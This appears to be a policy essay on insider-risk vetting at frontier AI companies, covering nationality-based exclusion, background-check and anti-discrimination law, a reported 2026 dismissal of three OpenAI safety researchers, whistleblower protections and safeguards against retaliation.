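Screening staff for foreign contacts may still amount to screening them by nationality. An engineer from Shanghai who phones her parents every week and flies home every year has continuing contact with Chinese nationals and travels regularly to China. A company that counted these as warning signs would flag nearly every Chinese employee who keeps in touch with family. To avoid this, it would need to ask what the relatives do, whether anyone has asked the employee for information, and how much harm the employee could do with their access.

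The test should also cover US citizens. A naturalised engineer with a brother in a foreign ministry may be under the same pressure as a colleague on a work visa. NIST reviews its own research partnerships, and its *Risk Determination and Mitigation NSPM-33* lists questions that a company could ask everyone. They cover conflicts of interest, foreign obligations such as venture capital, failure to disclose, and the sensitivity of the position. The venture-capital question would have covered Alfozan's role at a Saudi investment firm.

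### The case for exclusion

Some people think individual vetting is too weak. After Alfozan's arrest, Palmer Luckey, who runs the weapons maker Anduril, and Shaun Maguire, an investor at Sequoia Capital, argued again that the technology industry should focus on hiring US citizens. Infobae's *El arresto de un ingeniero de OpenAI reavivó temores* (2026), a Spanish version of a Washington Post article, reports that Maguire accused Silicon Valley of extreme naivety about foreign espionage.

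The most developed proposals concern the Energy Department's national laboratories, which also work on AI. In January 2026 eleven Republican senators asked the department to ban Chinese nationals from the laboratories, according to *Cotton, Senators to Wright*, from Senator Tom Cotton's office. MeriTalk reported that the department had approved about 3,200 Chinese nationals for access to laboratory sites and projects in the 2024 fiscal year. In a second letter in June, Cotton and Senator Mike Lee called the numbers "a systemic exposure of our National Labs", quoted in IANS's *Chinese Access to US Labs Draws Senate Scrutiny* (2026).

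Their bill, the GATE Act, has been before the Senate since March 2025. Senator Mike Lee's office blames Democrats on the energy committee for blocking it (*Lee, Cotton Sound Alarm on Chinese Thieves in American Labs*, 2026). A House version would bar nationals of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba from all 17 laboratories, according to the Washington Free Beacon (*Congress Moves To Prohibit Foreign Adversaries From Accessing Sensitive US National Labs*, 2026). None of these proposals would apply to a private AI company.

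The senators point to China's National Intelligence Law, which obliges citizens and organisations to support state intelligence work. If Beijing can compel an engineer by threatening her parents, her honesty when hired offers limited protection, and no interview about her character will reveal a threat that nobody has yet made. This is a serious objection to relying on vetting, but it also applies to US citizens with relatives within Beijing's reach. The argument supports limits on what any one person can take, which work even when an employee acts under duress.

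A ban would also exclude people with strong reasons to resist Beijing. Homeland Security News Wire's *Silicon Valley Steps Up Screening of Chinese Employees to Counter Espionage* describes a Chinese computer science student in the United States, named only as Zheng, who was seeking political asylum and hoped to work against Chinese cyberattacks. He would count as a Chinese national under the GATE Act's approach, but he would no longer be a foreign person under export law if he won asylum.

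### How many researchers a ban would affect

AI companies do not publish the nationalities of their staff. Khawam and Schnabel cite an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, that about 70 percent of leading US-based AI researchers were foreign-born or foreign-educated in July 2023. They also cite the think tank MacroPolo, which found that 38 percent of researchers publishing at leading AI conferences had earned their first degree in China, up from 29 percent five years earlier.

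Both figures overstate how many people an export order would cover. Many of these researchers have become citizens or permanent residents, and an American who studied abroad also counts as foreign-educated. The conference authors also include academics and people working in other countries. Compared with a ban based on export law, a ban based on birthplace would affect many more people and a ban on Chinese nationals would affect fewer.

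According to Infobae, Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI's national security team said in April 2026 that a significant number of the company's employees were not US citizens and that some were Chinese citizens. *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies* (Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) reported that she called foreign hires a "national strategic asset" and asked for a faster route to citizenship. OpenAI benefits from easier hiring, so she has a stake in the policy. But the company had no obvious reason to exaggerate its dependence on foreign staff while officials were worried about spies.

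Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* argued that if the government applied the June order to every developer, building frontier models might become unprofitable and perhaps illegal, because so many foreigners work on them. Khawam and Schnabel cite a report in The Information that the administration had earlier discussed barring foreign employees from frontier models, until companies objected.

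### Nationality as a predictor of theft

A rule against foreign persons would not have covered several people in recent criminal cases. Alfozan had been a permanent resident since 2020, so the rule would not have restricted his access. In February 2026 US authorities charged three Iranian-born engineers with stealing trade secrets from Google and other companies. The Western Journal's *Days Before Iran Strikes, DOJ Charged Silicon Valley Engineers* (2026), citing the Daily Mail, reports that one was a naturalised citizen, one a permanent resident and one a student on a visa. An export restriction would have covered only the student. All three have pleaded not guilty.

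A rule based on birthplace would have covered all four, along with thousands of their colleagues. Measuring how well nationality predicts theft would require comparing the rates of theft among foreign staff and other staff, and nobody appears to have published that comparison for AI companies. Arrest figures would be a poor substitute, because investigators who concentrate on one nationality will find more offenders of that nationality.

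The rows below assume, for the sake of argument, that foreign staff are more likely to steal weights, as the advocates claim. They use invented figures for the hypothetical company with 2,000 staff, two of whom would steal weights if they could. In the first row, 800 employees are foreign persons, each five times as likely to be a thief as a colleague outside that group. In the second, 100 are nationals of one rival state, each twenty times as likely.

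| Group excluded | Expected thieves in the group | Loyal people excluded per thief | Expected thieves left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 foreign persons, five times the risk | 1.5 | 519 | 0.5 |
| 100 nationals of one state, twenty times the risk | 1.0 | 97 | 1.0 |

Nationality is informative in both cases, but about 99 of every 100 people excluded in the second would never have stolen anything. Limiting access to 50 people reduced the expected number of thieves with access to 0.05 in the earlier example. This lowers the risk of theft more than excluding people by nationality does, and nobody loses a job because of their nationality.

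A company could apply both measures. If 20 of the 50 were foreign persons with five times the risk, replacing them with other staff would reduce the expected number from 0.05 to about 0.02. That is a real gain if the guess about risk is correct, but the company would lose 20 specialists. It might get a similar gain by requiring two people to approve every copy, which would also cover the remaining 30.

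A foreign intelligence service that could not place its own nationals because of a ban could recruit Americans, as Cuba did with Ana Montes. A citizens-only workforce therefore still needs every other protection. The Montes case is not evidence of how often citizens spy compared with foreigners, because US agencies rarely give foreigners access to secrets.

### The China Initiative and its costs

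The Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, is the main recent example of an American security programme organised around one country. It prosecuted people rather than vetting staff, but many of its targets were researchers whose ties to China had drawn suspicion. C4ISRNET's *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors' China ties* (2026) reports that prosecutors charged dozens of ethnic Chinese scientists with fraud and later dropped nearly all the charges.

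That outcome does not mean Chinese espionage was imaginary, since the initiative also covered hacking and corporate theft, and prosecutors won some convictions there. The academic cases often depended on whether a scientist had disclosed a Chinese post or grant when applying for US funding. An undisclosed post is a conflict of interest and may deserve a penalty, but investigators who treat it as a sign of spying will pursue many people who have stolen nothing.

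In 1999 the authorities arrested Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-American scientist at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, on suspicion of spying for China. They held him in solitary confinement for nine months before the spying case collapsed. The Los Angeles Times attributes the collapse to the case's reliance on his friendliness with Chinese scientists. Lee did plead guilty to one count of mishandling defence information, which a check on how he handled files would have found without examining his friendships.

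Excluding foreign researchers can also pass their knowledge to the rival state it is meant to guard against. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting America's S&T Ecosystem* argues that refusing to fund researchers because of their affiliations, and then revoking their visas, makes it more likely that a hostile state will acquire them. The best-known precedent is Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist in California who lost his security clearance in 1950. The United States let him leave for China in 1955, and he went on to lead its missile programme. One case cannot show how often this happens, but an AI researcher forced out of an American company still knows its training methods.

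Automation could repeat these mistakes on a larger scale. C4ISRNET reports that the Pentagon plans to use AI to examine the Chinese ties of professors it funds, and that intelligence veterans worry the software may get the timing and nature of research partnerships wrong. David Cattler, who ran the agency responsible for clearance investigations until September 2025, said such tools were "for decision support to help the people, the human analysts". An AI company that searched its employees' publications for foreign co-authors would need someone to read the papers before it acted on the results.

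### National origin and citizenship

US law treats national origin and citizenship differently. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by national origin, which covers a person's birthplace and ancestry. A company that gave a Chinese-born American a harsher interview than a colleague born in Ohio would risk violating Title VII. Section 1324b of the immigration code forbids discrimination by citizenship status in hiring and firing, but protects only citizens, refugees, asylees and most permanent residents.

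These protected groups largely match the people whom export law does not count as foreign persons. An AI company can therefore usually deny an engineer on a work visa access to a controlled model without treating a protected permanent resident differently from a citizen. It cannot lawfully use the export rules to justify hiring only citizens, because those rules do not require it to exclude permanent residents. A company that followed Luckey and Maguire's advice literally would face this problem with an applicant such as Alfozan.

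Both laws have security exceptions that depend on a government requirement. Title VII lets an employer reject someone who does not meet a security requirement imposed under a federal statute or executive order. The citizenship rule lets an employer distinguish by citizenship when a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. A company that sets its own nationality rule has no such requirement to rely on, and voluntary vetting help under NSPM-11 probably would not supply one.

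A private vetting scheme is easier to defend if the company asks everyone with the same access the same questions. Even then, the company should check whether its adverse decisions mainly affect people from certain countries, and whether the factors behind that result are relevant to protecting weights.

### Investigative reports and criminal records

California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) applies when an employer hires an outside firm to look into someone's character or way of life. The employer must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry in writing, get the person's written permission, and let them request a copy of the report. An employer that investigates the person itself avoids the rules on outside firms, but must still generally give the person any public records it collects.

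Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that this can stop companies from checking for foreign influence. In his view, "a counterintelligence assessment is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate". A planted agent who read such a report would learn which part of his story had failed, and his intelligence service could prepare the next candidate better.

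An innocent applicant can also use the same copy to discover that the investigator confused her with someone of the same name. Successful appeals against FBI refusals in pathogen research show that such errors occur. An AI company could disclose factual findings and withhold its methods, much as nuclear plants remove the names of sources, but California law would have to allow the omission.

Khawam and Schnabel propose that the government keep the sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation on access. They also suggest that Congress could override California's procedures for defined sensitive AI jobs and leave the rest of the law in place. Either change would make counterintelligence checks easier. But a company that receives only a recommendation cannot judge whether the facts justify it, and applicants cannot correct information they are not shown. An independent reviewer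 cleared to read the file would reduce both problems, but the proposal does not include one.

California's Fair Chance Act separately limits the use of criminal records. Most employers may not ask about convictions until they have made a conditional offer. Before withdrawing the offer because of a conviction, they must consider how serious the offence was, how long ago it happened and what the job involves, and give the applicant a chance to respond. For convictions, then, applicants at Californian AI companies already have the written criteria and the hearing that RAND's scheme and the SL5 draft leave out, although the employer is still the reviewer.

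Article 10 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets a company process criminal record data only under official control or where EU or national law authorises it. The AI code's commitment to background checks does not obviously provide that authorisation, because the code is voluntary and does not mention criminal records. A developer with offices in Paris and Dublin would need a basis in French and Irish law, and the checks it could run might differ between the two offices.

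Britain has a similar rule, and the Data Protection Act 2018 lists the conditions an employer can rely on. Any employer can ask an applicant for a basic certificate, which shows convictions that the law does not yet treat as spent. More detailed certificates are available only for listed kinds of work, such as teaching and health care. A frontier developer in London could see the spent convictions of people who guard its weights only if Parliament or ministers added those jobs to the list.

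## Conduct rules and staff who speak out

Laws on background checks limit what a company may find out about its staff, but they do little to protect an employee who loses her access after criticising the company. Safety researchers often discuss unreleased models with outside experts, and a company can treat such a conversation as part of the job or as a breach of confidentiality. A manager can therefore use a rule about reliability to punish dissent, and an employee who did leak secrets can claim that the company is punishing her for her views.

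### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI said it had dismissed three people for mishandling sensitive information, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. The three, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, worked on AI safety and had recently voiced their worries in public. Korbak had written in September that he was "quite unhappy" with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

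*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times, describes the leak inquiry that preceded the dismissals. On 1 September, the news site The Information claimed that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI, which closely guards the internal designs of its models, began looking for the source. Its security officers asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had set their chats with Ryan Greenblatt on the messaging app Signal to disappear. Greenblatt was then chief scientist at Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety. A week later OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

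The two sides agree on several points. OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, though it says this was not the only reason for the dismissals. OpenAI had assigned Korbak to work with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI risks, on the inquiry into the Hugging Face hack, and METR had hired Greenblatt to help, so Korbak's job involved some contact with outsiders. Wang had opened a sensitive email addressed to an executive, but OpenAI says it did not object to her having access to the mailbox.

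OpenAI and the three safety researchers it fired disagree about almost everything else. OpenAI says the three broke clear policies, and that its investigation found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter they published" (Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). It has not publicly identified the information or the breach, and it denies dismissing anyone for raising concerns.

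In the letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny being The Information's source. They say Balesni removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them, and that senior people knew about his work with other companies. Wang says she had asked OpenAI to remove her access to the mailbox and reported her mistake within minutes. They also mention a rumour about a shared board-level memo and say OpenAI never raised it with them. Greenblatt denies leaking to The Information.

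The researchers told the Journal that they never received a written explanation. Balesni says that in his exit call OpenAI told him he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations" (KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026)). Korbak says OpenAI cited the way he communicated with METR as its reason and gave no further detail (Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026)).

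The public evidence does not show who is right. OpenAI may be unable to describe a leak without repeating the secret, and the researchers have good reason to present their conduct favourably. If the Signal messages are gone, neither side can easily prove what they contained.

According to the researchers' letter, 394 OpenAI employees had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 open letter calling for slower AI development. There are no reports that OpenAI dismissed signatories in large numbers, which counts against the simplest explanation, that it retaliates against staff for public criticism. But a company can tolerate public criticism and still object to staff working closely with outside investigators.

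A better test would be how OpenAI treated other employees who used Signal to message outsiders. Korbak calls disappearing messages a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley. If many colleagues used disappearing messages and kept their jobs, the rule on messaging does not explain the dismissals. On 29 October, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI to say by 13 November what the three had shared, and whether it had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*).

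The researchers say that while they worked on the Hugging Face inquiry, OpenAI was still writing its policies for it. Anthropic has since adopted a clearer rule, under which its employees should share information with the METR staff who work inside the company, except in listed categories such as model architectures. Employees can follow such a rule without guessing, and the company can show how someone broke it.

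Wang warned former colleagues that "you could be next, without being told why," according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. Korbak says colleagues have told him they are now afraid to raise concerns. His account is second-hand and comes from one side of a dispute. But such fear would be understandable even if OpenAI was right to dismiss all three, because staff who do not know what their colleagues did wrong cannot tell which conversations to avoid.

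### Earlier disputes at OpenAI

In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, the researcher who had warned board members about Chinese infiltration, and his colleague Pavel Izmailov. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* relayed a report that the company accused both of leaking information, though it was unclear what information. Aschenbrenner later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had sent a document about safety to outside researchers for comment after removing anything sensitive. He said OpenAI had told him that it dismissed him, instead of giving him a warning, because of his security memo. OpenAI has denied that his warnings led to his departure.

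If Aschenbrenner's account is accurate, the company retaliated by penalizing him more harshly than it otherwise would have. A reviewer who asked only whether he had broken a rule might have upheld the dismissal on appeal. To detect retaliation, the reviewer would also have to ask how the company treated other employees who did the same thing. His warning was about espionage, so punishing him for it would discourage the reports the company needs to protect its weights.

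Rules unrelated to secrecy can raise the same suspicion. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company cited sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and said her objections played no part. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost no one in her position can prove retaliation.

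OpenAI also used to restrict what people could say after leaving. In 2024 the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested shares by refusing to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. Senator Chuck Grassley also wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about allegedly illegal restrictions in its agreements, according to Grassley's office.

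A confidentiality agreement can protect a model's design or a security system's layout. A non-disparagement agreement also covers criticism based entirely on public facts, so it does nothing more to protect weights.

### The Oppenheimer hearing

The best-known American case of dissent treated as a security risk is that of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. In 1949 he chaired a committee that advised the Atomic Energy Commission against a crash programme to develop the hydrogen bomb. The commission suspended his security clearance in December 1953. Most of its charges concerned his past links with communists, but one concerned his opposition to the hydrogen bomb.

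In 1954 a three-member board found Oppenheimer loyal and unusually discreet with secrets, but recommended by two votes to one against restoring his clearance. The majority called his conduct over the hydrogen bomb "disturbing" and faulted him for not supporting the programme with enthusiasm after the president approved it. They treated a disagreement about policy as evidence about his character. The Atomic Energy Commission confirmed the result by four votes to one, but it dropped the hydrogen bomb from its reasons and relied on his character and associations.

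The security officials' one substantial complaint was that Oppenheimer had told them a false story in 1943 about an attempt to obtain secrets for the Soviet Union. Such a lie would also be serious under today's clearance guidelines. But the commission knew about the episode when it cleared him in 1947, and returned to it after he had opposed an important policy.

Oppenheimer had written charges, lawyers, witnesses and a reasoned decision, which is more than any AI company promises its staff, but the process was still unfair. His lawyers could not see some of the documents used against him, and the FBI listened to his conversations with them and passed on what it heard. The commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, was a longtime opponent of his who helped choose the board and then voted on its recommendation.

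In December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the commission's decision because the commission had followed a flawed process and broken its own rules.

### What US law protects

Most US whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the dangers that worry AI staff involve no illegal act. California's SB 53 and a bill in Congress are meant to fill that gap. Federal labour law protects some collective protests even when no one has broken a law.

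| Law | Who has protection | Subject | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, general rule | Employees in California | Violations of SB 53 | Government agencies, supervisors, colleagues who can investigate |
| SB 53, wider rule | "Covered employees" | Catastrophic risks, even if legal | State attorney general, federal authorities, supervisors, covered colleagues who can investigate |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Current and former employees and contractors | Security lapses, violations of federal law, failure to respond to serious dangers | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, supervisors, colleagues who can investigate |
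| National Labor Relations Act | Most private employees except supervisors | Joint action on pay and working conditions | Can include the public |

SB 53's wider rule covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes the boundaries of that group as unclear. Critical safety incidents include some thefts of weights, so a security engineer who guards the weights would probably qualify, but a researcher who only trains models might not. Lawmakers removed contractors from the protections before passing the law, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

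SB 53 also bars contracts and company policies that prevent protected disclosures. But journalists and private safety organisations are not among the permitted recipients (Counsel Stack), so the researchers' messages to Greenblatt would not have qualified. If they had reported a catastrophic risk to the state attorney general or their own managers, they would have had a much stronger claim, though they would still have had to contest OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing them.

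The federal bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, is better suited to staff with access to weights because it protects reports about any security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI technology. A memo like Aschenbrenner's fits that description. However, the bill protects internal reports only if they go to a supervisor or to someone "working for the employer" who can act on the problem, and a company might argue that an outside director is neither.

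An employee who won a claim under the bill would get her job back, with double back pay and compensation. She could not sign these rights away. The ban on retaliation covers blacklisting, which would matter if AI companies began to share conduct records. The bill's burden of proof comes from the law on airline whistleblowers. The employee must show that her report contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. This burden of proof would help with the difficulty that Sayidali and colleagues describe.

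The bill has been before the Senate since May 2025. Senator Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, and it was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If it does not pass before the new Congress meets in January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), but the bill already has sponsors from both parties.

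The National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", even if they have no union. A joint complaint about searches of personal phones would fit this description well, because it concerns how the company treats its staff. A joint statement that AI development is moving too fast fits less well, because the signatories would have to connect it to their own working conditions.

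### An engineer signs an open letter

Suppose an engineer with weight access signs *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter that asked the US government to pace AI development. In a post quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Wang said that she and 1,385 others had signed it and guessed that they made up 8 to 10 percent of all staff at frontier developers. At the hypothetical company with 2,000 staff, 9 percent would be 180 people.

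Signing would be a poor reason to remove someone's access. Assume again that two of the 2,000 would steal weights, and that signatories are five times as likely to do so as their colleagues. The expected number of thieves among the 180 signatories is then about 0.7, so the company would remove access from roughly 270 loyal people for every thief. The factor of five is invented, and signatories could be less likely to steal than their colleagues, because someone who wants AI development to slow down has a reason not to give the weights to a competitor.

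The engineer's legal position is weaker than her moral one. SB 53 would probably not cover her signature, because she has not disclosed any information about a danger. The federal bill would not help either, for the same reason. Labour law might help if the letter concerned working conditions. Her best protection is probably California's limits on employers' control of their employees' political activity.

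A fair rule would let the company ask her the same questions as everyone else with weight access:

- Has anyone asked you for confidential files, for access, or to interfere with your work?
- Have you shared confidential information outside the channels the company allows?
- Do you have a paid role or another obligation that conflicts with your duties?
- Do you understand how to report a danger without breaking the access rules?

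The company should not ask why she signed, who else did, or whether she thinks it should stop building more powerful models. Her answers would reveal her opinions and those of her colleagues, and managers could use them to identify critics. The company could ask more if it had evidence about her conduct. If a campaign organiser asked for the date of an unannounced training run and she gave it, the company could investigate her as it would an employee who gave the date to an investor.

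If a security team examines only the logs of employees who signed a public statement, it will find small breaches only among them. The company should review everyone with the same access on the same schedule, and start an extra review only in response to an alert that would prompt one for any employee.

### Leaks from conviction

An employee who leaks secrets out of principle can do as much damage as one who sells them. Balesni wrote publicly that he thought AI was more than 10 percent likely to kill all humans. Nobody has accused him of sabotage, and because he stated his view openly, OpenAI could easily discuss it with him. But someone else with the same belief might conclude that they had a duty to publish a secret design or damage a training run.

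A well-intentioned leak can still benefit people the leaker did not mean to help. Korbak and colleagues used a version of this argument to defend themselves against an accusation of leaking. They said The Information's article had damaged their efforts to get companies to limit designs that humans cannot monitor, so they had no reason to leak. That makes the accusation less plausible but does not disprove it, because people sometimes misjudge what a disclosure will achieve.

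A company must be able to suspend access quickly without first establishing a motive. It can consider motive later, when choosing a penalty. An employee who sends a regulator a short description of a danger exposes far less than one who posts an internal repository online. A whistleblower rarely needs to hand over the weights, because the authorities can require the company to let experts test the model.

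Whistleblower protections could also help a dishonest employee. A spy who expects to be caught might file a safety complaint so that his dismissal looks like retaliation. A company with logs of what he copied could still meet the federal bill's burden of proof. That would be harder, and should be, if the company's only evidence were a suspicious chat and a manager's loss of trust.

### Safeguards against retaliation

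| Safeguard | How it would help | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Written criteria | Staff know which outside contacts and messaging apps the company allows | Managers can enforce the rules selectively |
| Decision-maker outside the line of command | The managers whom an employee criticised do not choose her penalty | The outsider needs to see secrets |
| Written reasons | The employee can answer a specific allegation | Details may help a real leaker |
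| Appeal | A second person can correct an error or an excessive penalty | It may come too late to save a career |
| Protected channel | Staff can report a danger without choosing an outsider to trust | The recipient may ignore the report |

The Oppenheimer case suggests that an independent decision-maker is the most important safeguard, because a hostile decision-maker can undermine the others. The internal review for nuclear plant workers is not independent, since the reviewer works for the company. An AI company could agree with its staff on a small panel of outside reviewers and give the panel access to the evidence under a strict confidentiality agreement. OpenAI has already let METR and Redwood examine internal records of the Hugging Face hack, so secrecy does not rule out outside review.

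The company could suspend an employee's access on the first day, give her the allegation in writing within a week, and have the panel decide within a month, though these deadlines are suggestions. Her salary and the vesting of her shares would continue until the panel decided, so the company would not save money by accusing her. The panel would compare her penalty with those of colleagues who had done the same thing, which would address Aschenbrenner's complaint. The panel could withhold the names of sources from her, but it would have to see the evidence.

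A working channel for concerns would prevent some of these disputes. SB 53 requires an anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates to the employee who reported and quarterly summaries for officers and directors, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). The summaries matter because executives may have reasons to dismiss a warning. Months before the Hugging Face hack, two OpenAI employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast to ship the models on time, according to the House Democrats' letter, which cites the New York Times. A summary might have put the employees' warning before directors who were not responsible for the release date. Anonymity is harder to provide, because colleagues in a small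 safety team may recognise who raised a concern from its subject alone.
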